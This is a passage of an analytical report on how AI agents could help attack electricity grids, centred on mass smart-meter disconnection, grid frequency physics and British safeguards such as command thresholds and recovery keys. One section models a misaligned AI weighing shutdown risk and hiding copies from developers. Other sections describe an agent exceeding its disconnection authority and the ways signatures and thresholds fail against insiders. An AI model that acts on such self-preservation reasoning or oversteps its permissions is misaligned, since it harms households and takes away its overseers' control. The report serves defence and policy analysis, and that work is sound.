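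In two other campaigns, AI seems to have helped attackers most by letting them try hundreds of targets, even if they got deep into only a few. Microsoft found that a group it links to the Chinese state had its AI agents try to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, the group went from first targeting an organisation to high-level access in under three hours. The security company CrowdStrike described another group in China that targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine.

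### Which limits AI agents relax

If GovAI is right that coordination is the main limit, AI agents weaken what has protected grids from the largest attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI programs could search tirelessly for weaknesses, adapt to defences and coordinate attacks on several targets, so that individuals could cause disruption that once required a government. It is hard to recruit a hundred human specialists and keep their plot secret. An attacker could run a hundred copies of a model without recruiting anyone, but the copies would need computing power, and a company that provides it may notice what they are doing.

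AI could also supply some of the specialist knowledge that attackers lack. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Russia's hackers may not have fully understood the grids they attacked or the electrical engineering involved. In laboratory tests in 2026, AI models performed well on unfamiliar industrial equipment. A model that can read the manuals for every type of control system would make fewer mistakes caused by such gaps in knowledge, though it might make other kinds.

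Differences in equipment between utilities have also made large attacks harder, because malware written for one site may fail at the next. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* describes thousands of American utilities with different budgets and security standards, which make it difficult to protect them all equally well. An AI agent can adapt to each site, so this variety is likely to slow it less than it slowed the fixed programs of 2016.

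The risk of discovery is much harder to remove, and it grows with every target. If each intrusion has a 5% chance of exposing the whole campaign, attackers have about a 60% chance of staying hidden across ten targets, but only a 0.6% chance across a hundred. If AI reduced the risk at each target to 1%, their chance across a hundred targets would rise to 37%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much depends on stealth. In Irregular's tests, stealth seemed to improve less than any other skill. Moving faster can also make intruders easier to notice.

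Staff can still drive to a substation and close the breakers by hand, as they did in Ukraine. An AI can't stop them by hacking, so to prolong the outage it would have to open the breakers again or make the staff afraid to reconnect anything. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports former American defence secretary Leon Panetta's concern that AI could speed up an intrusion and hamper recovery from it. Keeping the power out for a week seems much harder than starting an outage, because thousands of engineers would know they were under attack and would be working to restore it.

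Utilities could weaken this limit themselves. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that human operators currently stand between an attacker and the physical equipment, and help the system recover. A utility that replaces them with AI gives attackers another system to manipulate and has fewer people who know how to run the grid by hand. But the paper also expects small and medium-sized organisations, which include many utilities, to gain the most from AI defences because they are short of money and expertise.

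GovAI's limit also depends on the attackers needing many targets. That is a fair assumption for power stations and substations, since each controls a small part of a large grid. But an attacker who controlled a single head-end would need much less coordination to cut off many customers, though not necessarily to bring down the grid.

### Would an AI fear retaliation?

States that could attack another country's grid mostly don't, probably in large part because they fear retaliation. GovAI expects that fear to restrain the most capable states outside active conflicts, and the known cases mostly fit this. Russia attacked Ukraine's grid after hostilities began in 2014, and the blackout in Caracas came during a military raid. The attacks in Poland and Britain show that the restraint is weaker for smaller operations, especially ones a government can deny.

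Fear of retaliation may therefore limit the size of an attack rather than prevent it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a scenario in which a state-level attacker wants to be able to cut off a large part of the American grid in a future crisis. The attacker aims to cause billions of dollars in losses without doing so much damage that the United States would certainly retaliate. About a million customers lose power, roughly as many as in Britain's 2019 blackout. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) notes that terrorists and other small groups have less to fear from retaliation than states do.

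Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. The Hacker News reports that CERT Polska attributed the attacks in Poland to a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group. The experts disagreed even though they had studied this adversary's methods for years. AI may make attacks harder to trace, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that this could encourage attackers who expect to escape blame.

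A misaligned AI has no territory, population or economy of its own that a government could threaten. People could threaten to shut it down, retrain it or take away its computing power, and an AI with aims for the future would have reason to avoid all three. But these threats deter an attack only to the extent that attacking makes those outcomes more likely. If *q* is the chance of shutdown if the AI does not attack, *r* the chance if it does and *V* the value it places on continuing to run, the added risk of shutdown lowers the expected value of attacking by (*r* − *q*)*V*.

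Suppose an AI expects to stay in service for a long time, with a 10% chance of shutdown if it behaves and 90% if it attacks. The threat of shutdown then lowers the expected value of attacking by 0.8*V*. If its developers plan to replace it next month, the chances might be 90% and 95%, and the threat lowers that value by 0.05*V*, one-sixteenth as much. An AI with copies that its developers couldn't find would also have less to lose. This calculation applies only to an AI that weighs consequences in this way, and nobody has shown that a current model does so when deciding whether to cause harm.

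Developers could try to strengthen the threat of punishment by promising not to shut down an AI that behaves, but the promise would be hard to keep. If they found evidence that a model was misaligned, they would have good reason to retrain it or switch it off even if it had never attacked anything, and a capable model could expect this. When an AI already expects to be replaced, fear of punishment is a poor substitute for controls that prevent it from cutting the power.

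If a misaligned AI running on servers in one country blacked out a city in another, the victim's government might wrongly blame the first country and retaliate against it. This risk gives governments a reason to supervise powerful AI systems on their territory, even if the threat of retaliation doesn't deter the systems themselves.

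## What happens when many smart meters are switched off at once

Someone who controlled a head-end could switch off many homes at once without breaking into any substations. Those homes could stay without power for a long time if their meters stopped responding to the supplier's commands. The sudden loss of demand could also destabilize the rest of the grid and cut power to people whose meters still worked.

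### Why suppliers wanted a remote off switch

Unpaid bills were the main reason for building a remote off switch into smart meters. As Anderson and Fuloria (2010) explain in *Who controls the off switch?*, when customers fell behind, suppliers used to fit a prepayment meter, which supplies only as much electricity as the customer has already bought. Fitting one could require a court order and a home visit, and in some areas the staff risked violence. With a smart meter, the supplier can move the customer to prepayment by sending a command. The switch then cuts the supply when the credit runs out and restores it when the customer buys more. The Italian utility ENEL had installed more than 30 million smart meters by 2010 and saved a lot of money this way.

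Changes of tenant were another reason. In a university town, where people move often, the supplier can switch off the power to an empty flat and restore it for the next tenant without sending anyone.

The switch could also make planned power cuts fairer. Utilities normally cut off a whole local line at a time, so homes that share a line with a doctor's surgery or a police station are spared. With remote switches, a utility could choose individual homes, or offer a cheaper tariff to customers who accept interruptions. Anderson and Fuloria thought suppliers should raise the price for a few hours rather than cut anyone off. They also expected some people to worry about who would control the switch, since a government could in principle use it to punish families who missed an energy-saving target.

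These purposes require very different numbers of disconnections. Suppose a supplier has four million customers who move house every five years on average. Even if it switched off every home between tenants, it would need only about 2,200 disconnections a day. Unpaid bills would add more, but those disconnections can wait a few hours. Only planned cuts during a shortage require switching off many homes at about the same time, and utilities already have another way to make them.

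### How many meters have one

Official statistics give the number of smart meters but not how many have an off switch. *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026) reports more than 42 million smart and advanced meters, but this includes gas meters and meters in small businesses. The share of homes with a smart electricity meter, 75%, is a better guide. In 71% of homes, or about 21 million, the meter is also communicating with the supplier.

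Most of those 21 million probably have the switch. Suppliers can change a smart meter's payment mode remotely, according to POST, the British Parliament's science office, and a prepayment meter has to be able to cut the supply when the credit runs out.

The United States had 128.4 million advanced meters in 2023, or 76.8% of all its electricity meters, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025). About 88% were residential in 2022, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *How many smart meters are installed in the United States*. Fewer than 128 million have a remote switch, because the total includes some basic models and University of Illinois' *Case Studies* says only that "many" smart meters have one. Nobody seems to publish the actual number. No single head-end reaches all these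 meters, because American utilities generally run their own.

### The scenario from 2010

Anderson and Fuloria imagine a country that installs tens of millions of smart meters under one head-end without working out how someone might attack them. An attacker takes over the head-end, orders every meter to cut the supply and makes them reject the supplier's commands.

Millions of homes then lose power for days, and some for weeks. Electricians and householders use cables to bypass the dead meters. People die from cold, failed medical equipment, or electrocution while handling live wires without training. Replacing the meters takes years, and meanwhile suppliers can't bill properly for the electricity people use.

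The paper lists possible attackers, including hostile states, terrorists, environmental activists, criminals seeking a ransom and disgruntled former employees. It was written long before today's AI agents, but an agent that controlled the head-end could do the same damage, because the meters respond to the command whoever sends it.

A mass disconnection could also happen without an attacker. Anderson and Fuloria point out that software updates sometimes disable computers. If an internet provider's update breaks 100 routers, technicians can fix them in a few hours, but a supplier whose update broke eight million electricity meters would face a catastrophe. An AI agent that wrote or installed a faulty update could therefore cause a mass disconnection without sending any disconnect commands.

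No such attack on a country's meters is publicly known. The closest evidence is a test in which researchers at the security company Mandiant got as far as sending a disconnect command to a smart meter, according to the trade publication Battery Power Tips. The test shows that an intruder can reach the switch at a real utility, but not that the same intruder could have switched off a million homes unnoticed.

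### When homes stay dark

*Cyber Attack Surface Analysis of Advanced Metering Infrastructure* (2016) separates attacks that deny power to individual customers from attacks that disrupt the grid itself. The harm to households grows with the number of homes cut off and the time they spend without power, so it can be severe even if the grid is working normally.

How long the homes are without power depends mostly on whether the supplier can still control the meters. If so, it may be able to restore everyone within hours, but otherwise somebody has to visit each home. Britain's large suppliers installed about 1.1 million gas and electricity meters between April and June 2026. At that rate, replacing 21 million electricity meters would take almost five years. Suppliers would find more staff in an emergency, and bypassing a meter is quicker than replacing it, but the figure still supports Anderson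 and Fuloria's expectation that full replacement would take years.

In *Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010), Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria call an attack on a country's electricity "the cyber equivalent of a nuclear strike". When the security expert Bruce Schneier posted the abstract on his blog (*Security Vulnerabilities of Smart Electricity Meters*, 2010), some readers thought the comparison was exaggerated. One pointed out that the large blackouts of 2003 in North America and 2006 in Europe hadn't felt like a nuclear war.

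Anderson and Fuloria give the example of a six-week power failure in the business district of Auckland, New Zealand, in the 1990s. About 60,000 of the district's 74,000 employees had to work from home or in other offices, and most of the 6,000 or so people who lived in its apartments moved out until the power returned. People coped because the rest of the city had power. If a fifth of a country's homes lost power in winter, far more people would need somewhere warm to go.

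Unlike a total blackout, a mass disconnection might spare hospitals, water works and other large sites. These often have different metering arrangements, and those that the head-end couldn't switch off would keep their supply as long as the grid stayed up. People without power at home could then still get water and medical care, and could shelter in public buildings.

### How fast the frequency would rise

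Whether the grid stayed up would depend first on how quickly its frequency changed. When customers disappear, the power stations are suddenly producing too much, and the surplus speeds up their generators. Engineers estimate the initial rate of change with a short formula:

Initial rate of frequency change = *f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2 × *H* × *S*)

Here *f*₀ is the grid's normal frequency in hertz, and Δ*P* is the sudden gap between supply and demand in gigawatts (GW). *S* is the combined rating of the spinning generators connected to the grid in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), a unit closely related to the gigawatt. *H*, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which those generators could deliver their rated output using only the energy stored in their rotation. The result is in hertz per second.

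In a hypothetical 50-hertz grid with *S* = 40 GVA and *H* = 4 seconds, demand falls by 1 GW if a million homes that each draw 1 kilowatt lose power at the same moment. The formula gives 50 × 1 / (2 × 4 × 40), so the frequency starts to rise at about 0.16 hertz a second.

The same answer follows from the energy in the generators. Their motion stores 4 × 40 = 160 gigajoules, and a surplus of 1 GW adds one gigajoule, or about 0.6%, each second. Energy grows with the square of speed, so 0.6% more energy means only about 0.3% more speed. This halving is the reason for the 2 in the formula. At 50 hertz, the frequency therefore rises by about 0.16 hertz each second.

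If only ten thousand homes lose power, the grid's frequency changes by about 0.0016 hertz a second, which would be lost among its normal movements. When the overreaching agent switches off forty thousand homes to reduce demand, the rate is about 0.006. Neither change would trigger the grid's automatic protection. That protection guards the grid by monitoring its frequency, so it wouldn't detect that forty thousand families have no heating. A utility would have to learn that from the meter system or from customers' calls.

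Assuming 1 kilowatt per home makes the arithmetic easy, but it is too high for some countries. A typical British home averages roughly a third of that over the year, so removing 1 GW of demand there would take switching off about three million homes.

With less inertia, a grid's frequency changes faster, leaving less time to respond. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) reports that Britain's operator aims to keep at least 96 gigajoules of stored energy on the system, down from 140 in 2022. At that level, losing 1 GW of demand would raise the frequency at about 0.26 hertz a second.

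### What automatic protection does next

The formula describes only the first moment, before anything reacts. Governors then reduce the flow of steam or water to the generators, and batteries absorb some of the surplus. Maksud and Lakshminarayana describe British battery services that start within half a second and respond fully within one second. After one second, the frequency in the example would be at most about 50.16 hertz. Britain's grid operator treats anything between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz as normal, so the batteries would be working before the frequency left that range.

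Load shedding can't help with a surplus, because it removes more demand. If the frequency keeps rising, relays disconnect generators. In Texas, where the normal frequency is 60 hertz, standard relay settings let a generator run for nine minutes at 60.6 hertz but only 30 seconds at 61.6, and disconnect it immediately at 61.8. The longer delays at lower frequencies give governors time to correct a small rise before relays disconnect generators.

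Disconnecting generators removes the surplus, but if the lost supply exceeds the lost demand, the frequency starts to fall. Load shedding may then cut off customers whose meters were not attacked. Operators would also have fewer generators running when they wanted to reconnect the homes.

Some small generators add to the uncertainty because their relays react to how fast the frequency changes as well as to its level. Britain used to set the limit at 0.125 hertz a second, which the rise in the example would exceed. It has been raising the limit to 0.5, and in some places to 1. When frequency is rising, losing a few small generators helps at first, but no operator chooses how many disconnect.

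The frequency formula leaves out voltage. A mass disconnection would leave many lines lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage, so a grid could handle the change in frequency and still have trouble with its voltage. High voltage was the problem behind the Spanish blackout of 2025.

### Why switching everyone back on is also dangerous

When a million homes are disconnected by mistake, power stations reduce their output to match the lower demand. If whoever discovers the mistake then reconnects all the homes at once, as they will naturally want to do, the result is a shortage as sudden as the original surplus, and the frequency falls.

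The shortage can be larger than the surplus was. Fridges, water heaters and electric heating normally switch on and off at different times, so only some of them draw power at any moment. After several hours without electricity, the homes are cold and nearly all the heaters run together. Many appliances also draw a brief surge of current as they start. If each home in the example drew 2 kilowatts instead of 1, the frequency would begin to fall at about 0.31 hertz a second, twice as fast as it rose. Local transformers could also overload, because utilities size them on the assumption that neighbours don't all use their full demand at once.

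Operators avoid this by reconnecting customers in blocks and letting the frequency settle before the next block. A supplier reconnecting meters from a head-end would need to coordinate with the grid operator, as Britain's local network companies are supposed to do after load shedding. An AI agent that had noticed its own mistake would need to do the same. If it quickly sent a million "on" commands instead, it could cause a wider outage than the one it was trying to end.

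Householders who bypass their meters make reconnection even harder to manage. Their homes come back on whenever someone finishes the wiring, and the supplier can't switch them off again to relieve the grid.

For the same reason, an attacker who cut off millions of homes and promised to restore them would need the grid operator's help to do so safely.

### Does a sudden change in demand cause a blackout?

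Researchers call an attempt to destabilise a grid by switching many customers' demand on or off together a load-altering attack. The best-known warning is *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018), which simulated an attacker who controlled many high-power household devices connected to the internet, such as air conditioners and water heaters. Most of its experiments increased demand by switching devices on rather than off.

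In a small model of the western American grid, a 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator. In a model of the Polish grid in 2008, a rise of only 1% started a cascade of 263 line failures that cut off 86% of demand. An estimated 210,000 air conditioners would be enough to cause that 1% rise. Even without line failures or frequency problems, a 5% rise in demand at peak hours could raise the cost of generation by 20%, because operators would turn to expensive reserves.

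A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, argued that these results left out much of the equipment that protects a real grid. They used a model of a real North American regional grid, unnamed at its operator's request, with more than 5,000 connection points. Each round of their simulation tracked the frequency at each point in the seconds after a change, then calculated the flow of power on every line and checked which relays would act and when. If a relay disconnected something, the next round started from the altered grid. This continued until nothing more tripped or the calculation broke down, which they counted as a blackout.

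Two features of this approach changed the results. The earlier work disconnected overloaded lines immediately, but the new model included the delay of real relays, which is longer when the overload is small. It also included load shedding. Huang and colleagues showed the effect of load shedding on a simple grid with three generators. When demand rose by 15% without load shedding, all three generators disconnected and the grid lost power. With load shedding, relays cut off 15% of demand and all three kept running.

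The table gives their main results on the large grid. A 1% change there is about 823 megawatts.

| Sudden change in demand | What the protection did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | Nothing; the frequency stayed within limits | Every customer, line and generator stayed connected |
| 10% rise | Cut off 5% of demand | No additional lines overloaded |
| 30% rise | Cut off 25% of demand | Parts of the grid ran at different frequencies, but there was no general blackout |
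| 30% fall | Disconnected 25% of generation | The frequency returned to nearly 60 hertz |

The last row is the closest to a mass disconnection of smart meters. The frequency passed 61.8 hertz within five seconds, and relays began disconnecting generators. The relays had different settings, so the generators didn't all disconnect at once. Much of the lost generation was wind power that supplied no inertia, so the remaining grid kept most of its ability to resist sudden changes in frequency.

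A 30% fall in demand on that grid is about 25 GW, or 25 million homes using 1 kW each. Few head-ends could reach that many homes. If the model is right, a large grid that is working normally could lose far more household demand than one utility could switch off through its meters and still avoid a general blackout.

The Polish result particularly surprised Huang and colleagues because the N-1 rule usually requires a grid to survive bigger disturbances than a 1% rise in demand. In Texas, for example, 1% of peak demand is about 700 megawatts, while the operator keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together. Huang and colleagues concluded that the Polish grid, as Soltan and colleagues had modelled it, probably didn't meet the N-1 rule.

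That criticism is strong, and the later study is the better guide to what a mass disconnection would do. But its result depends on the protection working as intended. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real blackouts have happened because a wrongly set relay failed to act, leaving the grid with two failures when operators had planned for one. They also assumed the lost demand was spread evenly and studied only one grid. A smaller grid, or one with less inertia, might do worse.

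Soltan's team has also worked on defences. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* describes ways to set each generator's output so that a sudden change in demand wouldn't overload any line, or so that operators could quickly clear an overload. Operators would then plan for an attack much as they plan for a broken generator under the N-1 rule.

### What newer simulations add

The studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the view that grids can withstand a single large change. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (2025) reports that the grid stayed stable after sudden, large, one-off changes in demand, in simulation and in real incidents, and eventually returned to its normal range. A single mass disconnection is a change of this kind, though the study doesn't show that grids can withstand every form of attack.

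Maksud and Lakshminarayana used the British grid operator's published model of the grid, with demand of about 40 gigawatts. They looked for the smallest sudden increase in demand that would lower the frequency to 48.8 hertz, where load shedding begins. Adding 500 megawatts of fast batteries made that increase half as large again. They didn't test a fall in demand, but batteries can also absorb power if they aren't already full. The result suggests that the equipment Britain is buying to cope with lower inertia also makes it harder to disturb the grid by changing customers' demand.

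Protection also relies on information, some of which travels over communication networks that could fail or be attacked. *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues, 2025) presents an open test environment that simulates the grid and its communications together, including frequency control and load shedding. Researchers can use it to check whether protection that works in a model of the power system alone still works when messages arrive late or not at all.

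Some of this research now covers other household equipment. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) studies how car-charging companies in Germany could divide their computer systems so that one break-in reaches fewer chargers.

None of these newer studies simulates a smart-meter head-end, so the best direct evidence on remote disconnection is older. *Delay Makes a Difference* (Temple et al., 2013) simulated attackers who could already send valid disconnect commands. It tested a simple change that makes each meter wait a random time before disconnecting. The delay prevents an abrupt change in demand and gives the utility a chance to notice and stop the attack. One version, in which a meter has a fixed probability of disconnecting in each short interval, greatly reduced the size of the attack.

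According to the University of Illinois, delays of two hours or less were enough and had little effect on the utility's daily work. If a million meters switch off at random moments over two hours, about 139 homes lose power each second. That removes only 0.14 megawatts of demand per second, which governors can easily follow. If staff notice after ten minutes and can cancel the commands still waiting, about 83,000 of the million homes will have lost power. With the same delay, a new tenant might wait up to two hours for power.

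## Controls that limit remote switching of meters

A random delay in the meter is one of several safeguards that can stop or slow a mass disconnection. Others work in the supplier's office, in the network that carries the command, and while engineers try to regain control after an attack. Britain's safeguards are unusually well documented because the Smart Energy Code, a public industry rulebook, sets out how companies may send commands to meters.

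### Who may send a command

In most British homes, a supplier's commands to the meter have to pass through the Data Communications Company (DCC), which is licensed to run the national smart-meter network. According to DCC's *Securing energy in a digital world*, the network is separate from the public internet and carries more than 40 million messages a day. Ofgem, the energy regulator, included a draft of the next licence in its *Consultation on the new Smart Meter Communication Licence* (2025) and expected to award that licence in early 2026.

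The supplier decides which of its staff and programs may order a disconnection. Keeping that list short prevents a junior employee or a billing program from cutting anybody off by mistake. It doesn't prevent deliberate misuse by an insider whose job includes disconnecting homes, or by an AI agent that the supplier has given the same permission.

The command also needs a signature, made with a signing key, which is a secret number used to prove that a command or software update comes from an authorised sender. The supplier's computer uses the key to calculate the signature from the text of the command, and the meter checks it with a matching number that isn't secret. The check fails if the sender lacked the key or if someone altered the command on the way. British meters must also check protection added by DCC, so a thief with a supplier's key would normally still need to get the command through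 DCC.

But a signature only shows whose key signed the command. If someone steals the key, the meter will accept the thief's commands as the supplier's. Commands from an AI agent that exceeds its authority, or from an insider, also carry valid signatures.

Some suppliers, such as those serving businesses, may communicate with their meters directly instead of through DCC, according to Smart Energy Code Company's *CPA Security Characteristic Smart Metering Communications Hub* (2026). They then do DCC's job themselves, and no second organisation stands between them and the switch. The network may also become less isolated. ISPreview's *Energy smart meters may soon link via UK home broadband connectivity* (2025) describes plans to connect some meters through the customer's broadband, which could expose them to the public internet. A meter would still reject a command without a valid signature,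 but far more people could try to reach the equipment.

### An independent count

DCC can stop a command with a valid signature if too many others arrive with it. It counts the commands from each company and the total from all of them, according to Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection*. It can also check whether a value in a message is unusually high or low.

Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures* requires each supplier to give DCC a threshold for each type of command and a period over which to count commands, from one minute to 30 days. If a supplier hasn't set a threshold for a critical command, such as cutting the supply, DCC sets it to zero, so an omission blocks disconnections instead of allowing an unlimited number.

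DCC quarantines commands that exceed the threshold and alerts the supplier. Someone at the supplier then has 120 hours to investigate and mark each command "Release" or "Delete" in a signed file, and DCC acts on the file within 24 hours. If nobody replies in time, DCC archives the commands and later deletes them, so customers keep their power even if the supplier's staff are confused or away.

Changing a threshold also takes time. DCC normally has 72 hours to process a new one, or 24 if the supplier gives a good reason for urgency. If the new number doesn't fit DCC's guidance, DCC phones a senior person at the supplier, using contact details it already holds, to confirm it. That person can insist on the number submitted, so the supplier makes the final decision about its own threshold.

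This works well against a faulty program or a thief who can send commands but cannot set the thresholds. It is weaker against an insider who can do both. DCC's own thresholds are a better defence against such an insider, because DCC investigates when commands exceed them and can order the supplier to delete the commands. An AI agent that manages disconnections should have no part in setting thresholds or releasing commands from quarantine.

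The protection this count gives depends on the threshold, which the published procedures leave to the companies. The supplier with four million customers needed about 2,200 disconnections a day for changes of tenant. A threshold of 3,000 a day would allow those and about 800 others. At that rate, disconnecting every customer would take more than three and a half years, even if nobody intervened. Disconnections of British prepayment customers who run out of credit needn't count toward the limit, because the meter can cut their supply without a new command.

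### What the meter checks

The meter is the last point where a remote switching command can be rejected. NCSC's *CPA Security Characteristic Electricity Smart Metering Equipment* (2021) lists the protections that a British electricity meter needs for certification. The industry's Security Sub-Committee took over the certification scheme from the NCSC in October 2024.

A certified meter checks that an authorised sender issued each command and doesn't carry out the same message twice. It can also store commands for later, and only an authorised sender can add, change or cancel them. Stored commands depend on the meter's clock. If the clock differs by more than ten seconds from the time supplied by the home's communications hub, the meter marks it as unreliable and sends an alert. The meter's security log holds at least 100 entries. Nobody can edit them, but new entries eventually overwrite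 the oldest.

A meter verifies the signature on new software when it arrives, but doesn't run the software until it receives a separate, authentic command naming that version. It checks the software for changes again whenever it powers up. These checks stop outsiders from installing software and catch damaged files.

These controls can't stop software that is wrong or malicious but properly signed. ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk* reports a warning from a critic named Hunn that a rogue programmer at a metering company could write code to switch off every meter on a chosen date. The government had asked GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to help design layers of security to prevent all the meters from disconnecting at once. DCC's count would not help in Hunn's example, because each meter's own software would switch it off without a disconnection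 command.

Anderson and Fuloria proposed addressing this problem partly by limiting what meters can do. Meters may run small programs that calculate the customer's tariff, and a mistake in one could cause an endless loop. The two researchers therefore proposed a restricted language that could describe little besides prices. For the remaining software, they wanted careful testing, a way to return to the previous version, and published designs that outside experts could criticise.

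They also proposed that the meter tell the customer about a planned move to prepayment and then wait perhaps fourteen days before switching. If thousands of families who had paid their bills got such a notice, some would ring the supplier long before the power went off. This does little against commands that have to take effect quickly, such as power cuts during a shortage. The notice would also have to cover every command that can lead to a customer losing power, and customers would have to read it.

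A meter needs both a notice period and a random offset, the delay that Temple and colleagues simulated. The offset prevents a sudden change in demand, but a two-hour wait is too short for notice to arrive by letter. A notice period alone wouldn't protect the grid's frequency, because all the meters could disconnect at the moment it expired.

### Why not give everyone an "on" button?

Anderson and Fuloria rejected the idea of putting a button on each meter that would let households restore their power after an attacker switched off millions of homes. They were concerned about theft, since a household that had run out of credit could also press the button. Criminals had already stolen a machine that issues prepayment codes and used it to sell electricity at a discount.

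South Africa's experience supports their caution. Anderson and Fuloria's 2011 survey, *Smart meter security*, describes prepayment meters in Soweto whose credit jumped to the maximum whenever the voltage dropped too low. The designers hadn't tested for this. Customers found the fault and began causing voltage drops by throwing chains over 11,000-volt power lines, and 55,000 meters had to be replaced. Customers willing to take that risk for free electricity would certainly press a button to get it.

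A button that gives a limited amount of electricity is more promising. Many prepayment meters already have one, which supplies about 20 kilowatt-hours to a customer who has run out of credit. A typical British home uses that much in about two and a half days. A home that needs 2 kilowatts for heating would use it in ten hours, which is long enough to find somewhere warm to go. At 15 pence a unit, the electricity costs £3, so the supplier can't lose much each time. But the button has to keep working when the meter's main software is faulty or under someone else's control, so it can't depend on that software's approval.

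### Getting control back

Once an attacker has disconnected homes, the supplier needs a way to regain control of its meters. Anderson and Fuloria looked for one in the control of nuclear weapons. Governments arrange for authority over the weapons to pass to other people if the leader dies, and in some cases junior officers can act together. Similarly, a supplier that has lost control of its meters needs someone else with the authority to switch them back on.

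Anderson and Fuloria's first idea was for every meter to recognise the keys of all six large suppliers Britain then had. If one lost its key, its customers could sign up with another, which would take over their meters. Suppliers would guard their keys carefully, because losing one would mean losing customers. But a thief who stole any one of the six keys could take over every meter in the country. To prevent this, they suggested that a takeover should need the approval of two companies, or of one company and the regulator.

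The regulator's part of the key could be kept in a device that normally allowed only a few thousand takeovers a day. This rate limit would apply to anyone who got hold of a supplier's key, but it would slow the rescue just as much. At 5,000 takeovers a day, moving four million customers to a new supplier would take 800 days, so the regulator would need a way to raise the limit in an emergency.

Their other idea was a backup key, which Microsoft already used for Windows updates. Each meter would accept its manufacturer's normal key and a backup key specific to its country. The backup key might stay in a bank vault until the regulator persuaded a court to release it. It could then be used to cancel a stolen key and authorise a new one. It would be less useful against an insider, who doesn't need to steal a key and might still work at the company after the keys were changed.

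In Britain, Smart Energy Code Company's *SMKI Recovery Key Guidance*, last updated in 2021, describes a recovery key and a contingency key. The Data Communications Company can't use either until a committee has agreed. The committee tries to meet on the day it hears of a problem, and it weighs the benefit to customers against the cost and the risk that using a key will expose that key. It has committed to testing the guidance in an exercise at least once a year.

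The affected supplier has to list the meters that relied on the compromised key, because DCC can't recover them without the list. A supplier whose computers are under attack might struggle to produce it, so the guidance tells companies to make sure their backup systems can.

The limits on commands can also slow recovery after an attack. A supplier that has stopped sending commands needs to send many more than usual to catch up, and DCC would quarantine those above the supplier's threshold. Smart Energy Code Company's *Implementing ADT changes in response to a Security Incident* (2024) proposed letting DCC raise suppliers' thresholds temporarily on the instructions of the Security Sub-Committee. The draft left open how many members would have to agree and how the thresholds would return to normal. Those details matter because somebody could talk the committee into a bad decision during an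 emergency.

These controls don't help if the meters no longer respond to remote commands. Anderson and Fuloria estimated that contractors might need a year or more to visit every house, and that replacing 100 million European meters would cost perhaps $20 billion.

### How far a cap stretches a million disconnections

In the hypothetical grid where a million homes each draw 1 kilowatt, if a rate limit lets no more than 10,000 disconnections take effect every ten minutes, disconnecting every home would take about 17 hours.

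Each group of 10,000 homes uses only 10 megawatts, too little to disturb the grid's frequency noticeably. The cap therefore removes almost all the danger to the wider grid, even if no one detects the attack. The number of homes that lose power still depends on how quickly someone stops it.

The table compares the cap with the two-hour random delay and with no limit. It assumes that disconnections are spread evenly over time under both limits, and that stopping the attack cancels any commands still waiting.

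| Time until staff stop it | Homes cut off with no limit | With a two-hour random delay | With the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,000,000 | About 83,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 hour | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2 hours | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 12 hours | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 720,000 |

If staff stop the disconnections within an hour, the cap keeps the power on in 940,000 homes. Staff can then reconnect the other 60,000 at the same pace, so each home is without power for about an hour. If staff take twelve hours to respond, the cap prevents much less harm. The cap therefore needs an alarm that goes off when disconnections approach the limit, and a person with the authority to stop them without first asking whoever sent the commands.

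This cap is also far looser than necessary, allowing 1.44 million disconnections a day, about 650 times as many as the supplier needed for changes of tenant. A second limit of 10,000 a day would still leave plenty of room, and a million disconnections would then take 100 days. The short-term limit protects the grid from a sudden change, and adding a daily one would also protect households if nobody stops an attack.

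Reconnection needs its own, higher limit. If a million homes had lost power and the same cap applied to "on" commands, the last home would wait another 17 hours. Reconnecting 50,000 homes every ten minutes would take about three hours and twenty minutes. If each cold home drew 2 kilowatts, each group would add 100 megawatts of demand, which a grid of this size could normally supply if its operator expected it.

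### Other countries' choices

The Netherlands has gone furthest, by leaving the remote switch out of new meters. In April 2009 its upper house refused to approve a bill that would have let the state prosecute people who turned down a smart meter. Its concern was privacy rather than blackouts, according to Anderson and Fuloria's survey. Dutch grid companies later dropped the switch from their specification, though some older meters may still have one. Neither an insider nor someone with a stolen key can cut the supply through a meter that has no switch.

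The drawback is that somebody has to visit the home. If one technician can make ten visits a day, the supplier with 2,200 disconnections a day would need 220 technicians to switch homes off and another 220 to switch them back on. A supplier can avoid many of those visits by leaving the power on in empty flats and billing the landlords. Visits to customers who don't pay are harder to avoid.

Germany puts a separate box, the smart-meter gateway, between the meter and outside networks. The Federal Office for Information Security certifies the gateway, and the company that administers it needs certification too. This makes it harder for an outsider to reach the meter or read its data, but it doesn't guarantee that an authorised company will send sensible commands. German household meters usually have no remote main switch, so the gateway has less remote switching to protect than Britain's DCC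 does.

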